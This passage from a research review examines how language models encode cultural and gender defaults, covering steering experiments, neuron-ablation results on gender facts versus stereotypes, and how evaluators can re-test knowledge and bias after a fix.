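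Han and colleagues conclude that training permanently destroyed some local knowledge, because steering never fully restored it. But their results show only that their steering vector couldn't fully restore it, and another method might recover more.

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports gains of at most 1.5 points from adding language vectors, and losses in some settings. These results and the small gain on CulturalBench suggest that steering raises scores by only a point or two on cultural questions not written for the steering experiment.

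*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from steering models during open-ended writing. AI judges found steered text from Gemma 2 9B more faithful to the target culture than text from prompts naming the country in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%. But for each country the researchers had chosen the weakest steering that already scored higher than naming the country, so part of this advantage comes from the selection. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone did worse than naming the country, but combining the two did better than naming the country alone.

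The gap may be shrinking. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates how well a model handles a language from how well it retrieves local knowledge in that language. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English. This fits Veselovsky and colleagues' finding that larger models have smaller gaps, but *The Masked Advantage* did not measure which country a model defaults to when the prompt doesn't specify one.

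### Whether gender facts and stereotypes share components

*GKnow* tested whether two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B, use the same components for gendered words and for gender stereotypes. The tests used 6,992 of the 91,490 short prompts in its benchmark. The prompts include factual ones, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", which should continue with "she", and stereotypical ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't".

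The researchers first looked for the circuit behind each type of prompt, which they defined as the smallest set of connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour on that type. They then tested each circuit on other types of prompt. In Llama, the circuit for naming a person's gender from a stereotype also reproduced all of the model's behaviour when the clue was a pronoun. They conclude that facts and stereotypes are "severely entangled".

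The reverse experiment gave a weaker result, with the pronoun circuit reproducing only 42% of the behaviour on stereotypes. The two circuits shared just 8% of their combined connections. The most likely explanation is that the stereotype circuit is much larger and contains most of the pronoun circuit. If so, stereotyped answers depend on the connections that handle ordinary gendered words plus many others, and a developer might be able to change those others safely.

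The researchers also disabled neurons, the individual units within a layer. They ranked neurons by their contribution to stereotyped answers and switched off the top 10 or 50, usually by fixing their output at zero. In an additional test they fixed the output at its average value instead. These are the results for 50 neurons:

| Model and method | Stereotyped answers, before and after | Correct factual answers, before and after |
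|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed at zero | 78.8% → 52.5% | 100% → 89.6% |
| Llama, fixed at average | 78.8% → 68.8% | 100% → 98.9% |
| Olmo, fixed at zero | 77.5% → 66.3% | 98.9% → 93.4% |
| Olmo, fixed at average | 77.5% → 61.3% | 98.9% → 73.1% |

Factual accuracy fell in all four cases, by an amount that depended heavily on the model and the method. With average values, Llama's stereotyping fell by 10 points and its factual accuracy by only about 1 point, while Olmo's factual accuracy fell by more than its stereotyping.

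Two further tests on Llama support the claim that the components are shared. Switching off 50 random neurons had no significant effect, so the damage did not come from disabling neurons in general. Switching off 50 neurons that ranked highly only for stereotypes left the shares of stereotyped and correct answers unchanged. The neurons that most influence stereotypes are therefore mostly ones the model also uses for facts.

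A developer who measured only stereotyping would have missed the harm, because disabling the neurons appeared to reduce bias. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar warned in *DiFair*, an earlier benchmark, that tests of neutrality overlook this kind of damage. When one of their sentences contains a clue to gender, a model should strongly prefer words of one gender. With 50 neurons fixed at zero, Llama's preference on these sentences fell from 46 to 15 points. *DiFair* combines neutrality and retained knowledge into one score, but an evaluator should also report them separately, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

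### Weighing the two results

The findings on countries and gender are compatible. Switching off a neuron removes everything it does, whereas steering makes a smaller change across many neurons. A model can use the same neurons for a fact and a default, but a developer may still find an adjustment that mainly changes the default.

The studies also measured different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that "sister" is a female word is part of understanding English, while knowing who won a race is knowledge about the world. If a developer disabled gender neurons to fix the Olympic default, the model might keep every medal result but become worse at telling "men's event" from "women's event" in the question. Its accuracy on specified prompts would then fall, and on the knowledge check it would wrongly appear to have lost the facts.

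The evidence suggests that developers can shift a default about countries slightly with little loss of general knowledge, and that removing gender components is risky. None of these studies tested both approaches on the same default. All the experiments on model internals used models with at most 12 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the results hold for today's largest models.

None of this undermines the knowledge check, which depends only on the model's answers. Shared components do matter when a developer tries to change the default without changing the knowledge.

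### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Calderon and colleagues found that a model can store a fact but be unable to recall it directly. When this causes a knowledge gap, letting the model reason before it answers may help more than training it on more data.

Clearer prompts are the easiest remedy for a default, and they help show what remains to be fixed. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), researchers rewrote vague Korean questions about images to make them explicit. Missing cultural knowledge then accounted for 19.0% of the remaining errors, up from 12.7%. The clearer wording had removed other errors, so this share could rise even if the number of knowledge errors did not.

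General instructions to avoid bias are less reliable than naming the group. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* compared models' answers with a survey of 695 people in four countries about who usually does various jobs and household tasks. When GPT-5.1 wrote scripts and stories about people doing those tasks, the genders it chose correlated with the survey at 0.45. Telling it to balance the genders lowered the correlation to −0.22, and telling it not to default to a male protagonist lowered it to −0.09. In seven of the eight models tested, these instructions pushed the results too far towards women. Asking for realistic demographics avoided that but did not reliably improve the results.

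For the Olympic questions, a developer can give a narrower instruction, such as to report both events with labels whenever the user names neither. The model then doesn't have to estimate a correct proportion of men and women, and its weights don't change.

Post-training can change a default more permanently, but it can also create one. Han and colleagues' training made their models choose British and American answers more often, and Mor-Lan and colleagues found more American answers after instruction tuning. New training data can shift a default too. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was tuned on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only one of the eight models in the survey comparison to lean more towards women in stories than in direct answers. Adding women's results to the training data might therefore change both the knowledge and the default, and the evaluator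 would have to measure both to tell which had changed.

### What to measure again after a fix

The evaluator should repeat the knowledge check after any fix and compare each group's accuracy with its earlier score. Suppose a model correctly identified 85% of the men's winners and 80% of the women's before the fix, and 74% of each afterwards. The gap has closed, but only because the model has become worse at both. A one-sided equivalence test on the same questions can show whether either group's accuracy fell by more than a margin chosen in advance.

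Repeating the open questions shows whether the default moved and whether it moved too far. The evaluator should keep reporting results for the 150 of 200 pairs in the earlier example where the model knew both winners. If the fix damaged some of the model's knowledge, the pairs it still knows may be the more famous ones, where its default could be different. The evaluator should also check that a request for the men's winner still gets the men's winner, since a strong correction could affect prompts that specify gender.

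If users also ask for longer texts, the evaluator should generate several responses to each prompt before and after the fix and compare how varied and stereotyped they are. The tests need to cover every language users write in. In the survey comparison, the shift towards men between direct answers and stories was small and not significant when researchers asked about India or Nigeria in English, but four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba.
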